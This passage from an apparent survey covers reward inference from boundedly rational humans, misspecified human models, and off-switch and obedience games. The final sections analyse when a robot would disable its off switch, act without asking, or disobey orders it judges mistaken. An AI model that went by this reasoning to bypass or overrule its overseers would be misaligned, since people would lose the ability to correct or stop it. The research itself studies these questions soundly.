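where σ is the sum of all the rewards, which the observer has to fix in advance. Suppose that after 100 lunches she has chosen cake 70 times, soup 20 times and salad 10 times, and that β = 2 and σ = 0. The estimates are 0.53 for cake, −0.09 for soup and −0.44 for salad.

The error comes partly from the observer's limited sample of her choices and partly from her own early misjudgements. If her estimates improve at a typical rate, the average error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T. But the guaranteed bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of her least likely choice, because someone who almost never picks the worse option gives the observer very little evidence of how much worse it is. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, that probability is 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.000045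 at β = 10, which makes the sampling part of the bound about 500 times looser.

The method needs the true β, because choices alone don't determine the scale of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the Boltzmann formula is a poor model of limited rationality, because a person would have to know the exact value of each option to follow it perfectly.

### Estimating reward and rationality together

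*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates the reward and the rationality parameter together in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player follows the Boltzmann formula given how the other plays, a situation economists call a quantal response equilibrium. The payoff is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and the players' noise is τ = 1/β.

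The scale of the reward is ambiguous here too, because the players' behaviour depends only on θ/τ. Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the vector θ has length 1. They first estimate θ/τ from how often the players choose each action. If that estimate is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, so τ must be 2 and θ must be (0.6, 0.8). They prove that θ and τ are then unique if the players' choices reveal the effect of every feature and are not completely random. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed rounds.

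In simulated games with a true τ of 2, the new method estimated θ with an error of 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct τ, but 0.50 when it assumed a τ of 1 and 1.04 when it assumed a τ of 4. Halving or doubling a vector of length 1 gives almost exactly these last two errors, so the wrong τ changed little besides the scale of the inferred reward. The new method matched the one that knew τ because it was given the length of θ, which was equally useful. If that length is wrong, the method still finds the relative weights of the features, but its estimate of τ is wrong by the same factor.

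The assumption matters when an assistant compares people. In the office heating example, Ana's choices imply that β times her gap in reward is 2, while for Ben the product is 1. If a designer sets both gaps to 1, the assistant concludes that Ana chooses more carefully and that their preferences are equally strong. The equal strength would come from the designer's assumption about everyone, and no record of their choices could disprove it.

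The method also recovers only how noisy the players are. If they shared a systematic bias, it would go into θ.

### Reading a rejection

Some of the bounded rationality that matters to an assistant is about its own suggestions. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because she doesn't want it, or because she has no time to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this choice in a paper from September. A user accepts a proposal with probability

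$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)}$$

Here ΔV is how much more she values the proposed state than the current one, κ has the same role as β, and d is the distance between the two states. The function g converts distance into difficulty, and ρ sets how much that difficulty deters her. In the experiments, g(d) = d².

Suppose κ is 1 and an assistant is unsure whether a user would gain or lose 4 points from a rewrite. She rejects it. If the assistant ignores the difficulty of checking the rewrite, her rejection multiplies the odds that she dislikes it by about 55. If the assistant accounts for that difficulty, and the rewrite is at distance 4 with ρ equal to 0.3, the factor is only about 1.4, because she would probably have rejected the rewrite even if she liked it. To find out more, the assistant can propose a small step in the same direction, which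 is easy to check.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals the most about ρ is one the user is more likely to reject than accept. In their example, with ρ at 0.5 and a gain equal to the distance, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. The most informative distance is about 3, where she accepts fewer than one proposal in five. An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted therefore learns too little about her.

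In one experiment, an assistant planned two proposals ahead and took into account how each response would change its beliefs. When large proposals were hard to check, it led simulated users to their preferred goal in 51.5 per cent of runs. The figure was 21.5 per cent for an assistant that learned about the user in the same way but planned only one proposal ahead, and 99 per cent for one that was given the user's parameters. When proposals were easy to check, planning two ahead did not help. The simulated users followed exactly the response formula that the assistant assumed, so the experiment tests the planning but not whether people respond this way.

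The model separates values from limits by attributing every effect of distance to limits. Zhu and colleagues justify this with evidence that people's preference for the status quo grows with the size of a change. But a writer may reject a complete rewrite because she wants the text to remain her own. The formula would treat her attachment to her draft as trouble with reading, so the assistant would try to lead her to the same rewrite in smaller steps.

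### Language models as the observed agents

If language models are going to play the human in assistance games, designers need to know whether a model told to want something acts as if it wants it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) develop a way to check this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave language models 24 personas, such as one that cares about the environment, and had them play three games in which private and common interests conflict, including one where the players share a resource that they can exhaust.

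Abels and colleagues model an agent in two parts. A utility function weighs four things: the agent's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment. A set of behavioural parameters allows for imperfect choices. These parameters describe how much the agent discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better action, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random. Abels and colleagues estimate both parts together from the agent's choices. Otherwise, an agent that overuses a shared resource because it doesn't look ahead would appear not to care about the environment.

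The joint model predicted new choices better than simpler versions and a model of a perfect planner. A model fitted to one game also had some predictive value in the others. By contrast, the preferences that Abels and colleagues inferred from 15 standard tests, mostly from behavioural economics, did not consistently predict what the language models did in the games. The personas produced recognisably different priorities, with deviations that varied by language model, game and kind of preference.

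Shah and colleagues assumed that the planner stays the same while the rewards change. Abels and colleagues let the planning differ between games and test whether the preferences stay the same. A bad split of behavior into preferences and errors could easily have failed this test, but a split with every sign reversed would pass just as well. They exclude that split in advance by assuming that agents aim for actions they value more.

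The persona provides an independent standard for checking the inferred values, which experiments with people seldom have, but it is still only an instruction. When an agent given a green persona drains the shared resource, it may not have adopted the preference, or it may have adopted it and planned badly. Abels and colleagues' estimate depends on which planning errors they included in the model.

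### What each method takes on trust

The best-supported assumption in these methods is that the observer knows the reward in some tasks, because an experimenter who sets the goal knows what it was. Even so, she knows it only for the tasks she sets. For a person's own goals, the assistant has to rely on a designer's judgement about what people are like:

| Method | What it assumes | What it recovers | Who vouches for the assumption |
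|---|---|---|---|
| Named biases (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman) | The person's errors are on the designer's list | Preferences, beliefs and the strength of each bias | The designer, from psychology experiments on other people |
| Shah and colleagues, known rewards | People plan alike in similar tasks, and the observer knows what they want in some | The planner, and the rewards in the other tasks | Whoever set or knows those rewards |
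| Shah and colleagues, near-optimality | People plan alike in similar tasks, and do so nearly perfectly | The planner and all the rewards | The designer, who judges people competent at the task |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Participants pursue the goal on the blueprint | How people build, and the goal of a new builder | The experimenter who set the goal |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no regret | People eventually do well | The preferred action in each state | The designer, who trusts people to outgrow their mistakes |
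| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Boltzmann | Noisy choice from improving estimates, with a known β and a fixed sum of rewards | All the rewards, with an error that shrinks | Whoever measured β, in tasks with known rewards |
| Virk and colleagues | Boltzmann players, and a reward vector of known length | The reward weights and τ | Nobody, since the length is a convention |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reluctance that grows with distance is a limit and not a preference | Preferences, and how hard the user finds it to check proposals | The designer, with some support from studies of status quo bias |
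| Abels and colleagues | Four listed concerns and a list of planning errors account for the choices | The weight on each concern and the size of each error | The designer, with the persona instructions as a partial check |

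## What a wrong human model does to the inferred reward

Any human model will be at least slightly wrong, because nobody has a complete theory of how people choose. Misspecification is the mismatch between the human model an assistant uses and how the person actually behaves. An assistant's model is misspecified if it assumes the wrong β, for example, or assumes that someone is teaching when they aren't. Better psychology would steadily produce better assistants if small mismatches caused only small errors in the inferred reward, but no realistic improvement in psychology would be enough if a tiny mismatch could reverse that reward.

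### Measuring the mismatch

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare human models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π* for how the person really chooses and π̃ for the assistant's model of her. In a given state, with a given reward parameter, the divergence is

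$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s,\theta)\, \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s,\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s,\theta)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's actual choices and the assistant's model of them is zero if the two agree, and infinite if the person sometimes does something the model gives zero probability. If she picks the better of two lunches 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 88 per cent, the divergence is about 0.08 nats.

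The worst-case divergence is the largest divergence over all states and reward parameters. The weighted divergence is the average over the states the human visits, calculated at her true reward parameter θ*.

In Hong and colleagues' analysis, the assistant chooses the parameter θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable, and its error is the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*. They set aside the ambiguities of the earlier sections by assuming that the data would identify θ* if the human model were correct.

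### A tiny mismatch with a large effect

Their negative result applies to problems with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose worst-case divergence from the model is arbitrarily small but whose reward parameter is far from the inferred one.

In a version of their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 prefer high numbers, and people with θ near 0 prefer low ones. The assistant sees one action, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that θ is almost 0, and that people with such a low θ follow the Boltzmann formula except in a window around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide, where their probability density is a billion times higher than the formula predicts. They choose an action in that window only about 6 times in 10,000, so the divergence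 between their behavior and the formula is about 0.01, yet the error in θ is nearly as large as it can be.

The general proof puts a narrow window like this around every recorded action. The width of the windows controls the divergence, and the designer of the counterexample is free to choose the true θ* far from the inferred one. At least one candidate always lies half the maximum distance away. (In squared distance this guarantees a quarter of the maximum and not the half that the theorem claims, as a θ̃ in the middle of the range shows. The conclusion doesn't depend on the constant.)

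Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to occur in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data fall. They did require each recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions are continuous, even the region around the most likely action can have a tiny probability. The chance that three actions in a row would all land in the window is about one in five billion. If the assistant saw a thousand of the person's actions, nearly all would lie outside the window and point to a low θ.

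### When small errors stay small

The positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. A model is strongly log-concave if, for every action, the logarithm of the action's probability plotted against θ bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with a fixed positive curvature c. As θ increases, an action's probability may rise and then fall, but once it starts to fall it can't rise again. In the paper's example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better.

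If both models satisfy the condition, the expected error obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\; \times\ \text{weighted divergence}$$

With unlimited data a short argument gives this bound. Let f(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s, θ) over the person's actual choices. The assistant picks the θ̃ that minimises f. Because of log-concavity, f rises from its minimum at least as fast as the parabola, so

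$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|^2 \ \le\ f(\theta^*) - f(\tilde\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the divergence of her behaviour from the model at θ*, minus its divergence from the model at θ̃. Divergences are never negative, so the left-hand side is at most the divergence at θ*. This version requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, a condition a designer can check.

The bound on the error depends heavily on the constant c. For a choice between two lunches with β = 1, where θ is the gap in value, the curvature is the probability of choosing one lunch times the probability of choosing the other. If the gap is known to lie between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error in θ of up to 0.67. If the gap can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the same divergence gives a bound of about 440 on the squared error, which is useless because the squared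 error cannot exceed 400. The constant is smallest for people who almost never make mistakes.

Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. An assistant that sees a person go up learns that θ is probably near one end of the range, but a person with θ = 1 goes up exactly as often as a person with θ = 9. A slight error in the human model could therefore determine which end the assistant infers. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on the bound where its conditions fail may get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

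They also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference. But the constant of proportionality can be so large that the bound exceeds any possible divergence. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500, while the divergence between two such models can't be much more than 150.

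### Landers and gridworlds

The experimental results are more encouraging than these constants. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, a simulated person could reach a goal worth 3, settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, or get trapped in lava. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The assistant assumed the person was noisily optimal and chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The person actually either underestimated how often moves went astray or discounted the future too steeply. As either bias grew, the divergence and the reward error both increased, but the reward error increased less than proportionally to the divergence.

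Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations, choosing among 32 candidates. Some simulated players misjudged how much sideways thrust the engines gave, and others had not finished learning the game.

In the test with human data, ten people played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human. They then moved the assistant's model of the human in steps from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. Small mismatches never produced a terrible estimate.

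The bound should work best on problems like the ones in these tests, where the assistant had one unknown number to find and the true value was always within the range it considered. The ten players were also pursuing an assigned goal rather than their own, like the builders in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

### The short-sighted walker

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational people and inferred their rewards with both the right and the wrong human model. They used simulations because, to learn real people's rewards by asking them, an experimenter would need to know which biases affected the answers.

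Their method starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Each bias changes one part of the planning calculation. Softening the maximum gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the transition probabilities P gives a person who is too optimistic or who misjudges her control over chance. Lowering the discount factor γ, or planning only a few steps ahead, gives a short-sighted person.

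When the assistant knew the bias and its strength, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. In 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, the most informative people after 30 steps were optimists, followed by people who overestimated how random outcomes were, and then by Boltzmann choosers with β = 10.

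A perfect planner acts the same way under all rewards that make the same plan best. In the simplest case, one action is worth θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the valuable action, so her choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ = 1 and 88 per cent if θ = 2, so an observer can infer θ from how often she makes mistakes, although this takes more observations when θ is large.

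Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In one 5 × 5 grid, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole and a smaller reward lies closer. A perfect planner walks around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An assistant that knows how far ahead she looks can therefore infer the small reward's value from her path.

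Suppose instead that the assistant assumes the human is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2. The calculation is simpler if she only picks a destination and ignores the walk. Three pairs of rewards are equally likely. The true pair is 4 for the far square and 1 for the near one, and she goes to the near one.

| Far reward, near reward | Belief before | After, with the correct model | After, assuming Boltzmann |
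|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 (true) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 4, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4, 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.994 |

The Boltzmann model gives very little probability to the human passing up a reward of 4 for a nearer reward of 1, so the assistant infers that the near reward must also be worth 4. It would have done better to ignore the human's choice. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that assuming Boltzmann choice could be worse than keeping the prior. Using the wrong model affected inference far more than which kind of irrationality the human had.

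The table also shows that irrational people are not always more informative. The short-sighted walker reveals as much here as a perfect planner would, but about different things. Her choices leave the assistant unable to tell the first row from the last. A perfect planner would have gone to the far square in the first two rows and the near one in the last, leaving the assistant unable to tell the first two rows apart.

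In a driving simulation, the assistant learned more from drivers who planned less far ahead. It had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to speed when she wanted to merge between two slower cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the assistant's typical probability for the true weight stayed at 0.25, no better than a guess. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, it rose to 0.50, because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

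The assistant's model of the person does not have to be perfect. In many cases an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did much less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This fits Hong and colleagues' results, in which moving the model closer to the person reduced the error. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, though their study did not try this.

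### Options the person never had

An assistant can also be wrong about what a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. The assistant assumes that she compared the two.

Suppose a shopper either wants value for money, which makes the cheap packet worth 1 point more to her, or loves flashy packaging, which makes the flashy packet worth 1 point more. She considers only the flashy packet, so she buys it in either case, and her choice gives no evidence about which she wants. An assistant that assumes she made a Boltzmann choice between the two packets with β = 2 multiplies the odds that she loves flashy packaging by 7.4 after one purchase and by about 400 after three.

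A wrong human model does the most damage when the person's best available choice looks to the assistant like the worst one. In one gridworld, a simulated person dislikes both lava and long routes, but every route open to her is bad, so she takes the least bad one. The assistant wrongly assumes that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, and infers that she likes both lava and long routes.

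A small example shows how strong this effect can be. She has two routes, one over 8 squares of lava and one over 9, and takes the first. The assistant considers two possibilities, that each square of lava is worth −1 to her or that it is worth +1, with β = 1:

| Lava squares on the routes the assistant thinks she had | What the odds favour after she takes the 8-square route |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 (correct) | She dislikes lava, 2.7 to 1 |
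| 2, 5, 8 or 9 | She likes lava, 113 to 1 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | She likes lava, 403 to 1 |

Freedman and colleagues generated 24 pairs of real and assumed option sets for each type of mismatch, and measured regret against an assistant that knew the real set. When the best route was missing from the person's real options, the average regret was 0.23 if the assistant's set included all her real options and 2.06 if it left some out. The largest regrets were 1.6 and 24.7, respectively. The median regret was zero for every type, so most mismatches did no harm, but a few caused large regret.

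Some mismatches cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two option sets, and a designer is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. If one mistake hurts the assistant, the reverse mistake helps it by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. A wrong set can help because it sometimes makes the assistant more confident of the true reward than the evidence justifies. This result doesn't cover the peanut shopper, because she would have chosen differently if she had seen both packets.

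Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. The peanut example shows the limits of this advice, because the assistant there had already assumed too many options. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people take "goal" to mean the end. The assistant assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. This wrong assumption produced a regret of 0.67. A mismatch is easy to notice only in the opposite case, when she does something the assistant thought impossible. The assistant can then fall back on a safe default.

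### Which errors the Boltzmann model survives

Chan et al. and Freedman et al. tested particular mistakes in the human model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) tried to identify every way an assistant can be wrong about a person without harm. They assumed unlimited data and allowed every possible reward function.

The effect of a wrong human model depends on what the assistant needs from the inferred reward. If it only needs a reward with the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for any person who, in every state, sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often. If the assistant also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model can have is a wrong β.

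Suppose a woman prefers cake to soup and soup to salad. Over many lunches she takes cake 50 per cent of the time, salad 30 per cent and soup 20 per cent, because the salad is easier to reach. An assistant that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational correctly infers that cake is her favourite, but it ranks salad above soup. This error does no harm while cake is available, but once it sells out the assistant will choose salad for her when she would prefer soup.

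The condition for finding the best policies excludes anyone who usually takes the worse option, such as the student with the late papers if she would rather be early. A model that assumes no errors is even less robust, since Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no mismatch. The maximum causal entropy model, which is related to the Boltzmann formula and comes from Ziebart's work, is between the two in robustness.

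None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions, even by the lower standard. Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in either would do little harm, and left the question for later work.

### A discount factor that is almost right

Later work refuted this expectation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. Calculating it involves removing from each reward function everything that never affects the ranking of policies, such as the cancelling bonuses on the commuter's way to the station, then rescaling what remains to length 1 and taking half the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

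They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's, however slightly, no guarantee can keep the error in the inferred reward below 0.5, which corresponds to rewards pointing 60 degrees apart.

For example, suppose a woman can receive 900 points today and repay 1,000 next year. If her discount factor is 0.9, the loan is worth nothing to her, and under the Boltzmann formula she takes it half the time. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the loan at 900 − 910 = −10. To explain why she takes it half the time, the assistant has to infer that she gets 10 points of enjoyment from borrowing itself. If her lunches are worth 1 point each, this mistaken preference outweighs her ordinary ones. If the assistant assumes 0.9001 instead, the inferred enjoyment falls to 0.1 points, but a loan a hundred times larger brings it back to 10.

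The same result holds for a wrong belief about the probabilities of outcomes. A gamble with equal chances of winning and losing 1,000 points has an expected value of zero, but an assistant that puts the chance of winning at 51 per cent values it at 20 points.

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model can safely be wrong about a person if and only if she behaves exactly as a Boltzmann chooser with only slightly different rewards would, by their measure of distance between rewards. Similar behaviour is not enough, because in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, such as the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the inferred reward.

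### Why the results disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are both about Boltzmann-like models and small mismatches, but they don't conflict because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards described by parameters that the data can determine, and in their experiments only one number was unknown. If payments are at most 3 points, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor lets the loan trick create an imaginary taste of only 0.03. Skalse and Abate don't limit the size of payments. They agree that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results. For example, if a person values only one event, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it no longer affects which policy is best. But they point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

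The theorems also measure errors in the inferred reward differently. Consider two women who are nearly indifferent between cake and salad. One values cake 0.01 points above salad and the other values it 0.01 points below. At β = 1, the first takes cake 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent, so a tiny error in the human model is enough to make one look like the other. Under Hong and colleagues' measure, this mistake has a squared error of 0.0004. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores the size of rewards, it has the maximum error of 1.

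Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be very close in squared distance and still rank every policy in opposite orders. But if β is 1, the women's near-random choices mean that neither would mind getting the wrong lunch. If β is unknown, the same choices could also come from strong preferences and very careless choosing, in which case the wrong lunch would matter. The optimistic measure is therefore appropriate when something other than the choices fixes the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, the pessimistic measure is safer.

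Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and mostly do not examine when strong log-concavity holds. Both objections are fair, and Hong and colleagues list the assumptions as limitations. However, Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every reward function, including those with enormous positive and negative rewards that almost cancel. They mention that a more probabilistic definition might give milder results. A designer with good reason to think such reward functions are rare has less to worry about than the theorems suggest, but that reason has to come from the prior.

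Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which collects their results and related ones, mentions richer psychological models and models learned from data, both discussed in the previous section, as ways to reduce the mismatch itself.

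A designer who follows either course still needs to know how large the remaining mismatch is, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal this. The weighted divergence compares what a person does with what the model predicts at her true θ*, so the same record can give different divergences. The student with the late papers hands in nine in ten late. If she values being late 2.2 points more than being early, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts exactly that rate and the divergence is zero. If she values being early 1 point more, the model predicts late papers only 27 per cent of the time, and the divergence is about 0.89.

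Every result in this section assumes that the person has a true reward, but someone like the cafeteria customer, whose wishes depend on how the food is displayed, may not have one.

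## How the human model affects deference and the control of information

An assistant's model of the person it helps also helps determine whether it asks her before acting, whether it follows her orders and what it lets her see. If it expects her to make mistakes, it can have reason to overrule her or keep information from her, even though they have the same goals.

### Who decides

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

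Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting unasked is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability q, deferring to her is worth

$$0.6\,(1-q) - 0.4\,q = 0.6 - q$$

so the assistant defers only while q is below 0.4.

The error rate the assistant assumes determines how much authority she keeps. If she errs 10 per cent of the time but the assistant assumes 45 per cent, it acts without asking and earns 0.2, when deferring would have earned 0.5. If she errs 45 per cent of the time and the assistant assumes 10 per cent, it defers and earns 0.15 instead of 0.2, which is a smaller loss. Overestimating her error rate also tends to last, because an assistant that never asks gets no answers that could correct its estimate.

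More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, the assistant defers only when q, her probability of being wrong, is below 1 − p, its own probability of being wrong. At the lunch counter, the human model determines both probabilities. With β = 2, the woman picks the wrong lunch 12 per cent of the time. After she chooses cake once, the assistant would be wrong 24 per cent of the time if it ordered cake for her, so it lets her choose. After she chooses cake twice, it would be wrong only 4 per cent of the time, so it orders without asking. If she then objects and asks for salad, the probability it assigns to her valuing taste falls back to 0.76, but it still brings her cake.

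Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it strictly gains if U might be positive or negative. Such a person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot benefits from her knowledge without risk. But a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. Their example of a person who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

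For a person who sometimes errs, they derive a formula. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(\text{she overrides the robot's best guess})$$

The first term depends on how steeply her approval rises with the value of the action. The second is the loss the robot would expect if something random, such as lightning, pressed the switch. If the robot assumes that her answer is unrelated to U, the first term is zero and the robot never gains by asking. The assistant that expected the woman to take any cake in sight made this assumption.

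Whether an assistant defers to a person can depend on how the human model relates her errors to the stakes, as well as on her error rate. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, so that acting without asking is worth 0.45. Two designers agree that the person wrongly refuses a +1 action 40 per cent of the time. The first assumes she errs at that rate whatever the stakes, which makes deferring worth 0.37, so the assistant acts. The second uses the Boltzmann formula, which puts her chance of allowing the −10 action at 1.7 per cent. Deferring is then worth 0.56, so the assistant lets her decide.

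A designer could protect the person's authority by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that this version models an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, and that its robot never learns her preferences. In the second paper's version, the robot learns from her choices. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot remains under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty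 about what she values. The paper also notes that someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake. An assistant that treats this as noise will raise its estimate of q and defer to her less.

### When obedience costs value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a human who gives an order at each step and a robot that infers her reward from all her orders so far, then decides whether to comply. They prove that the best robot follows every order if and only if the human never errs. If she does err, a robot that has the right model eventually earns more reward than an obedient one, and in the long run it follows only optimal orders. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this eventual gain, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants.

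The guarantee depends on the model being right. If β is wrong, a robot that ignores the prior and picks the best-fitting reward still behaves the same, because β affects only the scale of that reward. The Bayesian robot, which is optimal when the model is right, behaves differently, because β affects how much weight it gives the evidence relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues also prove that, with a noisily rational human, the best-fit robot follows the first order whenever any other reward-inferring robot would. They therefore suggest that the theoretically optimal robot may be the wrong one to build.

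Leaving out a feature the person cares about does more damage than including an irrelevant one. In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot may disobey too much because no reward it considers can explain an order. For example, if an assistant assumes that the value of a heating setting either rises or falls steadily with temperature, "medium" can never be the single best setting, so someone who asks for it won't get it.

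Milli and colleagues use such orders as a warning sign. Their robot obeys the first ten orders whatever reward it infers, and checks for each one whether the reward inferred from that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, it stays obedient. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were.

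The check can't detect a wrong model of the person's planning. The student with the late papers usually starts on dates that fit a preference for lateness, so her assistant passes. When she resolves to start six weeks ahead and tells the assistant, it treats the instruction as a slip and schedules her to start four weeks ahead. A person can also lose control without making a mistake, because the inference ceiling described by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can leave her with no action that would correct the robot.

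### When each side sees only part of the situation

The person in the original off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

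| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. Their average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The optimal assistant therefore runs the code without asking half the time, even though the human makes no errors of reasoning.

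The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, code A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and code B is worth −5, 3 and 3. When she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to always ask, and the pair earn 1 on average. When she sees the whole number, it does best to run A without asking and ask only about B, and they earn 4/3 on average. She can then infer from being asked that the code is B, and the full version number lets her reject it on 1.0 and accept it on 1.1.

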